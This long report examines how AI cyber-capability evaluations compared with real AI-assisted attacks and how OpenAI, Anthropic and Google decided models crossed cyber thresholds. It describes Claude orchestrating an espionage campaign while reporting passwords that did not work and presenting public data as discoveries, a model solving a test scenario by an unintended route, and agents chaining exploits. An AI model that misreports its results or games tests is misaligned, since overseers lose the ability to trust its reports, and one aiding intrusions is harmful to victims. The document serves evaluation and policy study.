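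Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. If five did, the success rate was about one in six. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a discovery, so the group had to check its results. The group mostly used standard open-source tools, and its own software mainly coordinated them.

Anthropic's report does not name the version of Claude used in the campaign, so outsiders cannot compare what happened with the earlier conclusions about cyberattacks in that model's system card. Incident reports would be much more useful for judging evaluations if they named the model.

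Anthropic offers a looser comparison between its evaluation results and the campaign. Before disclosing the campaign, it had argued that models had become useful for cyber operations, partly because its evaluations showed cyber capabilities doubling in six months. It expected further progress but was struck by how quickly the abilities had developed at scale. The evaluations were therefore right about the direction of progress, but Anthropic was still unprepared for the timing.

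A broader test of the evaluations came a year later. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published in November, described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", ready-made scaffolds originally built for authorised security testing. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers combined these with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The framework getting the most attention, Artex, was reportedly behind a break-in at the European Commission in October.

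The problem extended beyond Europe to the United States, where CISA had responded to numerous such incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026).

The NCSC found that the frameworks made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but exploited no new weaknesses. The frameworks looked for systems exposed to the internet, tried lists of weak passwords, and abused the interfaces that programs use to exchange data. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* adds that the attackers did not rely on new memory flaws, or even on known flaws that victims had failed to fix.

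Two of the most prominent tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, measure how well a model turns software flaws into working exploits, but these attacks relied on a different skill. A model could score zero on both tests and still be very good at trying weak passwords on thousands of machines. AISI's ranges were more relevant. In April, AISI concluded from them that Claude Mythos Preview could exploit weakly secured systems, and it urged organisations to attend to basic security. The autumn attacks hit this kind of system, though the attackers did not need a model that strong.

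A 2025 NCSC forecast also did well. The NCSC judged it highly likely that, up to 2027, AI would increase the number and impact of intrusions by improving existing methods rather than creating new ones. It based the forecast on what attackers were already doing with AI, which may be why it was right about the kind of attack.

Exploit tests may still predict harm later, even if they don't now. In September, Sanabria (2026) wrote in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that he had seen no increase in the use of zero-days. He guessed that criminals were doing well enough with flaws that had been public for years. Two months later, Amazon reported a campaign against universities in East Asia in which, according to Eurasia Review, the attackers found and exploited a previously unknown flaw. This is one case, and other attempts in the campaign failed. But if defenders fix their weak passwords, attackers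 will have more reason to use the skills that exploit tests measure.

The real break-in that most closely matches a test result is the Hugging Face incident, which involved no human attacker. Epoch AI points out that agents in that incident chained several exploits together to gain more and more access, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in Irregular's tests. This is good evidence that the ability carries over to real systems, but it doesn't help predict how many criminals will use it.

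### The case against capability tests

Lukošiūtė and Swanda, who both worked at Cisco, argued in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) that capability tests alone cannot measure risk. Events since then have supported some of their premises better than others.

A risk assessment identifies a hazard, estimates how often it will occur, and estimates the damage. Choosing a skill to test identifies a hazard, and the model's score supplies part of the frequency estimate. The rest of that estimate and the damage estimate are missing. This objection follows from the definition of risk and still holds. Some testers now report the cost and duration of a successful attack, as AISI did for Zero Energy, which helps a little with estimating frequency.

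They then argue that attackers adopt an AI tool for reasons a score does not measure. The tool may cut costs, let them attack many victims at once, or require less expertise. It should also be at least as good as existing methods at avoiding detection. The frameworks used in the autumn attacks fit most of this, since they were free to download, cheap to run and able to work at scale. But attackers adopted them even though they were easy to detect. Stealth seems to matter less when many victims are not watching or cannot react in time. In one incident Microsoft described in November, an AI agent took five minutes to go from searching public code for passwords and keys to extracting secrets from a cloud service.

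They argue that the damage depends on who adopts the tool, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and whether it lets more people attack. New kinds of attack have mattered less than this implies, since the attacks the NCSC saw used old methods and still led to intrusions and disrupted victims' operations. There is more support for the idea that AI lets more people attack. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware made with AI. The 2026 edition covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. CyberScoop reports that the cases include a group of Chinese undergraduates producing exploits, and that Anthropic concluded AI had removed state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals. That conclusion is very broad for evidence that comes from one company's banned users.

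Lukošiūtė and Swanda's historical premise has held up least well. They pointed to abilities that researchers had studied intensively but criminals had hardly used. One was the use of "adversarial examples", inputs subtly altered to fool a model. The paper that introduced adversarial examples had more than 18,000 citations, yet they found a striking lack of documented cases in which attackers had used the technique to do harm.

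Lukošiūtė and Swanda's other example was phishing. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but the FBI recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023. An industry group saw attacks rise gradually until March 2023 and then drop sharply, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away web addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda inferred that writing the email was probably not what limited phishers. This is a reasonable inference and a good warning against testing a skill just because a model has it. But they also acknowledged that attackers might be adopting the technology slowly. Agent-led attacks rose in late 2026, well after tests had shown that agents could carry out many steps of an attack, which suggests that a year or two without a rise in attacks is weak evidence that an ability is harmless.

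Finally, as a case study, they wrote 100 requests of the kind an attacker might make to a chatbot in the middle of an operation, phrased them neutrally, and gave them to three models of the time. The table shows how often each model helped and how often its answer was right.

| Model | Complied | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93% | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90% | 33% |

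Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the danger moderate, though the scores alone might have suggested it was serious. They reasoned that a chatbot that answers questions speeds up known techniques but doesn't let complete novices carry out attacks or let experts attack far more victims. They said they would worry more if a model with public weights and no safety training became much more accurate, or if someone released tools that automated the later stages of a ransomware attack.

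Much of this has since happened. Artex and Cairn are free, work with open models, and automate far more than answering questions. By the paper's standards, the risk is now considerably higher than it was in early 2025. Its conclusion that scores are not enough still stands, but that is not a reason to worry less about high scores. The paper also discusses the objection that broad testing gives early warning of abilities attackers have not yet adopted, which events have since strengthened.

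### What tests of a model alone miss about people

Most cyber evaluations test the model without a human partner, so they don't count partial attacks that a person could finish. A model that completes nine steps of a ten-step attack but always fails the tenth has a success rate of zero, even though it would do most of the work for a hacker who can do the tenth step.

If AI does a share *a* of the work and people's time is what limits a group, the same people can do

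1 / (1 − a)

times as much as before. AI's 80–90% share of the tactical work in the espionage campaign implies five to ten times as much. Individual stages show an even larger saving. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, while the operator spent five to twenty minutes. A strict test of autonomy would count neither as a success.

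Anthropic estimated these figures from its own records with no comparison group, so nobody knows what the same hackers would have achieved without Claude. It is also unclear how much time they lost to its false reports.

Testing a model alone can exaggerate uplift as well. An expert may already be able to do what the model does, perhaps with an existing tool. A novice may not notice when the model invents a password or misreads a result. Lukošiūtė and Swanda therefore recommend measuring what attackers can do without AI and with the tools they already have. They also want testers to compare costs, citing a 2024 METR finding that AI cost about one-thirtieth as much as human labour on tasks both could do.

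Controlled trials would be the best evidence, but few exist. The trial in Meta's CyberSecEval 3 dates from 2024, so it cannot show how much today's agents help. RAND's work on novices was not a controlled comparison of people with and without AI.

A useful trial today would randomly assign both novices and professionals to work with or without an agent whose safeguards were off, and would also run the agent alone on the same exercise. If people with the agent did better than both people alone and the agent alone, the gap between their results and the agent's would measure how much a test of the model by itself had missed.

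Such a trial should probably measure more than technical skill. Anthropic concluded from 832 accounts it had banned that orchestration, the ability to organise models and tools into a working operation, now separates high-risk users from low-risk ones. If that is right, giving volunteers a single puzzle would not test the skill that matters most. Giving them several networks to attack at once, over a few days, would be better.

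### Was Claude Mythos Preview a leap?

Outsiders can sometimes check a developer's claims without waiting for attacks. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model was a leap forward in both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 had matched it on several benchmarks and had been released without causing a catastrophe. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and came to different conclusions about finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them.

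The exploitation index combined about fifteen benchmarks. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval of 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap slightly, but the evidence fits Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploitation.

The model's ability to find vulnerabilities was harder to assess. Epoch AI knew of no public test of this skill that models had not saturated, so it used real-world records instead. Anthropic had given selected organisations access to the model through Project Glasswing, a programme to secure important software. Across 21 notable organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

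This supports Anthropic less strongly than it seems to, because the programme also included up to $100 million in credits for using its models. The May figure is 3.62 times the baseline. If spending on the search had tripled, and the number of flaws found had risen in proportion, a further increase of only about 21% in flaws found per dollar would account for the rest. Returns usually diminish as the easy flaws run out, so the true improvement could be larger. To separate the effect of the model from the effect of the spending, someone would have to run an older model on the same code with the same budget.

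The one hard case, curl, gave the opposite result. The maintainers of this widely used and heavily checked software had already searched it for flaws with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably in judging which flaws were serious and raising fewer false alarms.

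The public evidence therefore supported one half of Anthropic's claim and left the other half uncertain. The sceptics' point that no catastrophe had occurred was weaker than either half, because only about two months had passed and attackers take time to adopt new tools. Records of flaws that defenders find are also much more complete than records of attacks, so they are a promising way to check whether a skill measured in tests carries over to real software, though they can't be used to predict who will misuse it.

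### How soon do attackers get the same abilities without safeguards?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot monitor how the model is used or withdraw it. How soon attackers can use a tested ability without safeguards therefore depends partly on how far the best open models lag behind the best closed ones.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured this delay in the summer of 2026. The strongest open model it tested was GLM-5.2, released in June. GLM-5.2 roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks, a lag of four months, and Claude Opus 4.5 on AISI's ranges, a lag of about seven months. Open models released between January and September 2025 had lagged by six to ten months.

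If a lag of four to seven months held, open models would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, and GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. AISI warns against this sort of projection because its results do not show whether open models can repeat the recent jumps. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, though, so the true lag may be a little shorter. Some attackers don't have to wait for open models, since they can buy illegal access to closed ones.

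Price matters as well as ability when an attacker chooses a model. A range run of 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model. Suppose Opus broke into half of a set of poorly protected networks and V4-Pro into only 5%. Each success would cost about $170 with Opus and $24 with V4-Pro. A criminal who doesn't care which of the networks they break into would choose the weaker model.

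This may help to explain the attacks of autumn 2026. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network, GLM-5.2 stalled at around step 11 of 32 on average. If attackers mostly used models of that class, the marked rise in attacks came from models that usually fail a test with no defenders. Newer open models and resold access to stronger ones may account for some of the rise. But a tester looking for the ability to take over a whole network would have seen little cause for alarm in GLM-5.2's result. A test better suited to predicting these attacks would give cheap open models many ordinary, badly secured systems and measure how many they could break into per dollar.

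## How did developers decide that a model had crossed a cyber threshold?

OpenAI's decisions are the easiest to follow because its system cards report the tests, their limits and the conclusion together. Anthropic had no cyber threshold when it made its most important decision. Google DeepMind has judged at least one recent model to be close to but below its threshold.

### OpenAI's three tests for High

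OpenAI began by examining past cyber incidents that had caused severe harm. It concluded that each had required three skills: discovering advanced exploits useful in real operations, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to do damage at scale or avoid discovery. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), which covers the coding model GPT-5.2-Codex, matches each skill with a test and describes what the test leaves out.

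- Professional-level CTF challenges test whether a model can find and exploit vulnerabilities. They follow scripted attack paths, so they leave out the planning, deception and adaptation of a real campaign.
- CVE-Bench tests consistency. It covers only web applications, and OpenAI considers flaws in these less important to attackers than flaws in operating systems.
- The Cyber Range, a set of simulated networks, tests whole attacks. The networks have no defences that could interrupt the model and less clutter than real ones.

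Because of these limits, OpenAI said that excellent results on all three tests were necessary but not sufficient for High. A model that falls short on any of them is therefore below High, but the tests can't confirm that a model has reached High.

Calling the tests necessary is a strong claim because it assumes that future attacks will require the same skills as past ones. Consistency is the least clearly necessary of the three, since attackers who can easily retry may not need it. However, OpenAI's threshold concerns more severe harm than a typical break-in.

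### GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex

In December 2025, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and leadership judged that GPT-5.2-Codex was below the High cyber threshold because it was not consistent enough. Its CVE-Bench result was strong but fell short of the indicator threshold. OpenAI reasoned that a model can't carry out attacks at scale if it keeps making mistakes, even occasional ones.

GPT-5.3-Codex came out seven weeks later and passed all three tests. OpenAI could not be certain that the model had High capability, but treated it as High because the company could no longer rule this out. The two models' scores were closer than the different verdicts suggest.

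| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Professional CTFs | About equal | About equal |
| CVE-Bench, single attempt | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range, all 15 scenarios | 53% | 80% |
| Cyber Range, the 11 scenarios used in December | 73% | 91% |
| Irregular, network attacks | 68% | 86% |
| Irregular, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 75% | 72% |
| Irregular, evasion | 52% | 53% |
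| Irregular, CyScenarioBench | None solved | None solved |

The CVE-Bench threshold is between 87% and 90% if OpenAI did not move it between the two releases. OpenAI ran 34 tasks three times each, so the gap between the models is about three successful attempts out of 102. If every attempt had the same chance of success, two equally good models would differ by at least three successes over half the time.

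If the gap between the models is real, OpenAI could reply that small differences in consistency compound. If an operation needed ten such exploits in a row, a model that succeeds 90% of the time would complete it about 35% of the time, compared with about 25% for a model that succeeds 87% of the time. But OpenAI would have needed roughly 1,800 attempts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that small.

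The Cyber Range gives better evidence that something had changed. The models had different results on six scenarios, and the newer model did better on five. If each model were equally likely to do better, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. The newer model did worse on Leaked Token, which OpenAI had made harder after GPT-5.2-Codex solved it by an unintended route. Without that scenario, the split is five to zero, and a split that uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

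How GPT-5.3-Codex solved the scenarios is more persuasive than the number it solved. The Binary Exploitation scenario requires a model to realise that a server is running a modified program, find a copy of the program, work out how it behaves and then break into the server. Earlier models managed this only when OpenAI told them the memory addresses they needed, but GPT-5.3-Codex did it without that help. In another scenario, it was the first model OpenAI had seen reliably control a machine over an unstable connection.

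Irregular's tests showed little sign of a jump. GPT-5.3-Codex did better than GPT-5.2-Codex on network attacks and slightly worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It scored below GPT-5.2 Thinking, an older general-purpose model, on both. These comparisons are rough because Irregular ran GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's scaffold and the two older models in its own. Scores could also change considerably between rounds. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 79% on network attacks in December, 11 percentage points higher than in the February comparison.

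CyScenarioBench is Irregular's test of long, multi-stage attacks, in which a model has to plan, choose between branches, respect constraints and recover when something goes wrong. Neither model could solve any of it. This is evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could not automate a whole attack on a reasonably hardened target, which is one of OpenAI's two examples of High capability. It is much weaker evidence about the other example, finding and exploiting individual vulnerabilities.

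A developer that required proof would not have classified GPT-5.3-Codex as High. OpenAI's more cautious approach was reasonable, partly because a false alarm would have caused users little inconvenience. Logged-in users kept default access to the model's cyber abilities, under monitoring, and only those who often used the riskier functions had to verify their identity. The December decision is harder to defend. If OpenAI was willing to act on doubt, a result three attempts lower was a weak reason to think there was no doubt in December.

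### Ruling out Critical for GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI treated its next leading models as High too, but by the time of GPT-5.6 Sol, the tests for High could measure little further improvement. The company had assembled a new set of 63 CTF challenges that GPT-5.3-Codex rarely solved, and Sol scored 96.7% on it. OpenAI then had to decide whether Sol was Critical.

It relied mainly on VulnLMP, an open-ended test in which the model spends days looking for flaws in widely used, hardened software and follows many lines of investigation at once. A crash counts only as a lead. For stronger credit, the model has to produce reproducible evidence that a separate checker confirms.

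According to OpenAI, Sol found bugs in the browsers Chromium and Firefox and produced some of the building blocks of an exploit, but never a complete exploit. In the model's system card, OpenAI says that Sol searched widely enough but struggled to judge which leads deserved more work and to turn crashes into control over the program.

OpenAI counted this failure as evidence against Critical. It concluded that two smaller models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, were also below Critical, because they had done worse than Sol on easier tests. AISI's results were consistent with OpenAI's verdict, as Sol did not complete Doing Life, a simulated network with antivirus software on every machine, although it reached step 21 of 23 in three of ten attempts.

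Both results were near misses, and a bigger budget or a better scaffold might have made either succeed. OpenAI acknowledged that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way of using a model or combining it with other tools. It cited this uncertainty as one reason for strengthening Sol's safeguards and releasing the model in phases, even though it had placed Sol below Critical.

### GPT-6 Astra

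On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and internal evaluations from the previous few days. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and monitored for risky actions whenever the model ran as an agent, including during training and testing.

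On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra met the Critical threshold. Many of the safeguards were already in place, so the company's precautions changed less than its standard of evidence did. In August, OpenAI had needed only strong results and some remaining doubt, but the September decision required evidence that Astra could do what the threshold's definition describes.

The best evidence that Astra had crossed the threshold came from expert-led assessments, in which it attacked a browser and an operating system under the supervision of OpenAI's specialists. Its perfect score on ExploitBench could not show this, because the test uses known flaws and the model may have remembered some of them. In the expert-led assessments, Astra ran in OpenAI's standard Codex scaffold with web access and up to 64 subagents, which can work on parts of a problem in parallel. The specialists were not allowed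 to suggest where to look or steer the model away from dead ends, as OpenAI says a person does in most AI-assisted research of this kind.

Astra first exploited the browser after 29 hours, in a version that lacked some of the public release's protections. The specialists then asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the public release, which took another 12 hours. When the browser opened a web page file, the finished attack escaped the sandbox, the barrier meant to confine a page's code, and ran commands on the computer.

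The missing protections did not invalidate the result, because Astra went on to break the official release. A person noticed the mistake and set the new task, but the model probably still worked "without human intervention", as the definition requires. Telling it which version to attack corrected the goal without giving any clue about how to reach it.

Astra needed less than 12 hours for the operating system exploit, which took it from an ordinary user's account to full control of the machine. This kind of attack is less serious than the one on the browser, because the attacker must already be able to run programs on the computer. OpenAI said in its announcement that Astra had combined multiple vulnerabilities, but wrote in the system card, published two days later, that Astra used one to complete the exploit.

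### What Irregular found

Irregular tested Astra and Sol on the same version of FrontierCyber. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. The table gives their success rates by the difficulty Irregular predicted.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (7 challenges) | 0% | 0% |

Astra was clearly the stronger model, but the difficulty ratings did not predict either model's results well. Sol did no better on Easy challenges than on Hard ones, and Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. The failures on all seven Elite challenges are therefore weaker evidence of a limit than they would be if the ratings were reliable. When Irregular tested Sol on an earlier version of the suite, it solved only 4 of 67 Hard challenges, which illustrates why Irregular has a rule against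 comparing results from different versions.

Astra also improved on long attacks. It solved nine of ten CyScenarioBench challenges at least once, and its average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for Sol. Seven months earlier, GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none.

Irregular concluded that attackers could use Astra to pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that Astra had not successfully attacked any fully hardened target. In one challenge, Astra found a new flaw in the JavaScript engine of a common browser and used it to run its own code. Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox for this challenge, so an attacker would need another exploit to take over a browser with normal settings. In OpenAI's assessment, Astra did escape the sandbox.

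Differences in the test setups may explain the gap. Irregular's environments had no public internet access, while OpenAI gave the model web access and dozens of subagents. The targets may also have differed. OpenAI has withheld the products' names and configurations to protect systems that may still be unpatched, so outsiders cannot tell whether Irregular would have called them fully hardened.

### Had Astra broken "many hardened" systems?

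Someone could defend OpenAI's verdict by pointing out that browsers and operating-system kernels are among the most carefully protected software in wide use, and Astra broke one of each in less than two days. Since it broke two such different systems unaided, it could probably break others. It also found two zero-days while working on the newer ExploitBench set, and for Irregular it found others in browsers, phones and cloud databases. "Many" could reasonably mean a large number rather than a large share, and even one in ten of the thousands of programs that important systems depend on would be hundreds.

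A sceptic could reply that most of these successes were not against hardened systems. Only the browser and the operating system were clearly hardened, and OpenAI chose both. Its specialists supervised "several" such assessments but described only two in detail, so readers do not know how often Astra failed. Irregular saw no success against a fully hardened target, and most of its Medium and Hard challenges remained unsolved. A browser and an operating system may also not count as "critical systems" if the phrase means systems like those in power grids and hospitals.

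The sceptic is right that the published evidence shows only that Astra can break some hardened systems. It is plausible to infer that Astra can break many, and the definition's second condition, which concerns new attack strategies, does not contain the word "many". OpenAI did not specify which condition Astra had met, although its summary for general readers paraphrases the first. Astra's later success on AISI's Zero Energy range is some evidence that it met the second, though the range had a misconfigured router and no human defenders.

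OpenAI was therefore right to treat Astra as Critical, though it has not shown that the model satisfies every word of the first condition.

### Anthropic's decisions

Anthropic had restricted a model for similar reasons five months earlier. It gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's systems. In testing, Anthropic found that the model could discover and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers with minimal human steering. Anthropic gave this as its reason for releasing the model only to a few partners, mainly for defensive work.

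Anthropic's description of these abilities is close to OpenAI's first condition for Critical. Mythos Preview might have qualified as Critical under OpenAI's framework long before Astra did, though Anthropic never had to decide whether the systems were "many" or "hardened".

Test scores played a limited part in the decision because Mythos Preview had saturated nearly all of Anthropic's cyber tests. Anthropic gave more weight to the model's work on real software. One newer test gave the model 50 groups of crashes in Firefox 147 to turn into working exploits, with the browser's sandbox and some other protections removed. Almost every success in 250 attempts relied on the same two bugs, so the high score showed that the model could exploit a narrow set of flaws very reliably. When Anthropic removed those two bugs, Mythos Preview still outperformed its predecessors. It exploited four distinct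 bugs in all, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably.

In external tests, an early version found no new way to escape a properly configured sandbox with modern patches. As with Astra, the developer reported success against well-protected software and the outside testers did not. Developers may get better results from their own models because they have more time and computing power. They may also define "well protected" more loosely. Giving outside testers the same targets, time and computing power would help show which explanation is right.

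Anthropic acknowledged that its judgements of what models can do increasingly depend on subjective impressions rather than easily interpreted results. It also reported finding oversights late in its evaluations that could have led it to underestimate the model.

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that models in this class had "reached a threshold where they present significant risks". To release one more widely, it offered the same new model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 is restricted, while Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as cybersecurity and biology.

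SC Media, a security news outlet, reports that about 200 organisations previously had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing. Fable's safeguards first check the model's internal activity for signs of misuse and then apply a classifier. They block suspicious cyber tasks or pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic considered Opus 4.8 generally much less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview.

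Anthropic assumed that Fable 5 had dangerous abilities, rather than arguing that it lacked them, and relied on safeguards to recognise dangerous requests. It therefore set the safeguards cautiously and accepted that they would sometimes block harmless work. It used the same arrangement in September for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Under this approach, small differences in hacking test scores hardly affect the decision to release a model, which depends much more on how often the safeguards fail.

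### Google DeepMind's decision

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the company's alert threshold for cyber but not the critical level, and Google kept its mitigations in place, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to AI companies' published documents.

Google bases its judgement largely on how far a model could cut the cost of high-impact attacks. Rodriguez and colleagues describe this kind of analysis, and so does Google DeepMind in a report on the earlier Gemini 3 Pro. High scores on difficult challenges are therefore not enough on their own to put a model at the critical level.

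Reaching the alert threshold does not by itself determine whether a model has crossed the critical level. Google DeepMind (2025) describes broader assessments that analyse a model's capabilities and explicitly determine whether the risk is acceptable. Google treated Gemini 3.1 Pro as below the critical level even after it reached the alert threshold. OpenAI handled a similar warning differently. When GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three indicator thresholds, OpenAI treated it as High until better evidence showed otherwise.

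If further evidence were equally ambiguous, OpenAI's approach would lead to stronger safeguards, while Google's could leave the model's classification unchanged. The comparison is not exact, because Google's critical level may be harder to reach than OpenAI's High, and Google may set its alert threshold lower to leave time to prepare.

### Scores, expert judgement and precaution

Benchmark scores influenced these decisions most when the models were weakest. In December 2025, OpenAI kept a model below High partly because it fell just short on CVE-Bench. Nine months later, OpenAI had retired that test, and no benchmark score could have shown by itself that Astra was Critical. This was partly because of saturation, and partly because OpenAI's first condition for Critical requires a model to find unknown flaws in well-protected systems, which a benchmark built from known flaws cannot test directly.

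Expert-led assessments can test this directly, but they are harder for outsiders to check. Anyone with enough money can rerun CVE-Bench and dispute the result, but nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the browser assessment without knowing which browser was tested. The specialists also worked for the company whose model they were judging. A company may want a low classification so it can sell a model with fewer restrictions, but it may also benefit from a high one, because calling a model dangerously capable advertises its power.

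Developers can make up for weak evidence by taking precautions, but the drawbacks depend on the safeguards. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the drawbacks were modest. For Astra, OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks and at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. Anthropic went furthest by not making Mythos Preview generally available.

OpenAI could make its verdict on Astra much easier to check, without naming any product, by publishing how many hardened targets its specialists chose, how they chose them, how long Astra spent on each and how many it broke. These details would not help an attacker find the targets, and they would be better evidence of whether Astra can break "many" hardened targets than any benchmark score in the system card.

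## How should a threshold allow for what the tests miss?

A developer that relies on an imperfect test can release a dangerous model with too little protection because the test missed what the model could do, or it can restrict a model that would have done little harm. A lower threshold makes the first mistake less likely but the second more likely. The best threshold depends on how often the test is wrong in each direction and how serious each mistake would be.

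### Who pays for each mistake?

When a developer fails to detect that a model is dangerous, most of the harm falls on people who had no part in the decision, such as the patients of a hospital whose computers stop working. Jackson and colleagues therefore class AI cyber risks as largely involuntary. The companies and governments that control these risks are not the people most exposed to them, and public opinion is slow to change safety standards.

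When a developer restricts a harmless model, it loses sales and its customers lose a useful tool. Defenders lose out too, because they need the same skills as attackers to find the flaws they fix. A programme for approved users, such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing, helps the organisations it admits. A volunteer who maintains a small but widely used piece of software may not be admitted, and would then have to keep looking for flaws with weaker tools.

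Restricting a model can therefore be less safe than releasing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a general release would let attackers exploit 40 flaws they would otherwise have missed, but let defenders fix 60 that attackers would otherwise have exploited. Attackers would then exploit 20 more flaws if the model were restricted than if it were released. Both numbers are very hard to estimate for a real model.

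There are still two reasons to be cautious. A developer can lift a restriction after a month, but it cannot recall published weights or undo an attack. It also bears all of the lost sales from a restriction but only part of the harm an attack does to other people, so it has an incentive to be lenient. Before it sees any test results, it should therefore write down how it weighs the risk of restricting a safe model against the risk of releasing a dangerous one.

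A simple rule turns that weighing into a limit. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, M the cost of missing a dangerous model, and R the cost of restricting a safe one. Restriction has the lower expected cost when

p × M > (1 − p) × R, or equivalently p > R / (R + M)

If missing a dangerous model does 20 times as much harm as needlessly restricting a safe one (an invented ratio), the developer should restrict any model with more than a 1 in 21 chance (about 4.8%) of being dangerous. This rule assumes that restriction prevents all the harm. Real safeguards don't, so the true cutoff would be somewhat higher.

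### How much doubt does a reassuring result leave?

Suppose a model fails a task on all sixteen attempts. The highest success rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce sixteen straight failures 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^16 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 17%

The test result is compatible with a 17% success rate, which would give an attacker a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in sixteen attempts, the same number the tester made.

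To be 95% confident that such an attacker has at most a 5% chance of success, the tester would need about 935 attempts in a row to fail. At $10 per attempt, the average in AISI's work with large budgets, that would cost about $9,350 per task. A large developer could afford this for a few important tasks. But the calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that the attacker's scaffold is no better than the tester's.

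The second calculation estimates how likely a model is to be dangerous after a test has cleared it. All the numbers are invented. Before testing, the developer thinks there is a 30% chance that the model has the capability. The test wrongly flags 5% of models that lack it. The table shows the results for 1,000 such models, 300 with the capability and 700 without it.

| | Test catches 70% of capable models | Test catches 95% of capable models |
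|---|---|---|
| Capable models the test clears | 90 | 15 |
| Other models the test clears | 665 | 665 |
| Share of cleared models that are capable | 12% | 2% |

Under the 4.8% limit above, the developer should still restrict a model that gets a "not capable" result on the weaker test, but should release one that gets the same result on the better test. The chance that the model is capable despite this result also depends on the starting estimate. If the developer had started at 60%, that chance would be 32% after the weaker test and 7% after the better one. A developer testing its strongest model yet should probably start with a higher estimate than it did for the previous model.

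A second test helps only if it misses capable models for different reasons than the first. With two independent tests that each catch 70% of capable models, a model that neither flags has about a 4% chance of being capable. If both tests miss the same models because they use the same small token budget, that chance stays close to 12%.

Nobody knows the catch rate of any current cyber evaluation. A developer could estimate it by running its standard test on models that others have already shown to be capable, using staff who do not know which models those are. Even if the test caught 19 out of 20, the lower limit on the catch rate would be only about 78%, and there may not be 20 suitable models. The test might also fail on the next model in a new way.

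The third calculation converts a measurement error into time. AISI estimated that the strongest models' time horizon rises from roughly 2 hours to 14 when the token budget is large. If 14 hours is right, the smaller budget hides a factor of seven:

log2(14 / 2) ≈ 2.8 doublings, and 2.8 × 4.7 months ≈ 13 months

AISI's estimate of the doubling time before the most recent jumps was 4.7 months. A government that watched only the small-budget figure would see it reach 14 hours about 13 months after models had reached that level.

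This assumes steady growth and a constant gap between the two budgets. If horizons doubled every three months instead, the delay would be a little over eight months. The model would have the hidden ability today in either case, so that delay is less reassuring than it sounds. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because AISI had few long tasks.

### Setting the indicator lower

The second and third calculations together are a reason to act on a test score well below the level that would worry the developer if the test were perfect. Lowering an indicator threshold usually catches more of the dangerous models but also flags more harmless ones. Suppose a lower threshold raises the catch rate in the table above from 70% to 95% and the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20%. Out of 1,000 models, the developer would miss 75 fewer dangerous ones and needlessly restrict 105 more harmless ones. The change is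 worthwhile if a miss does more than 1.4 times as much harm as a needless restriction.

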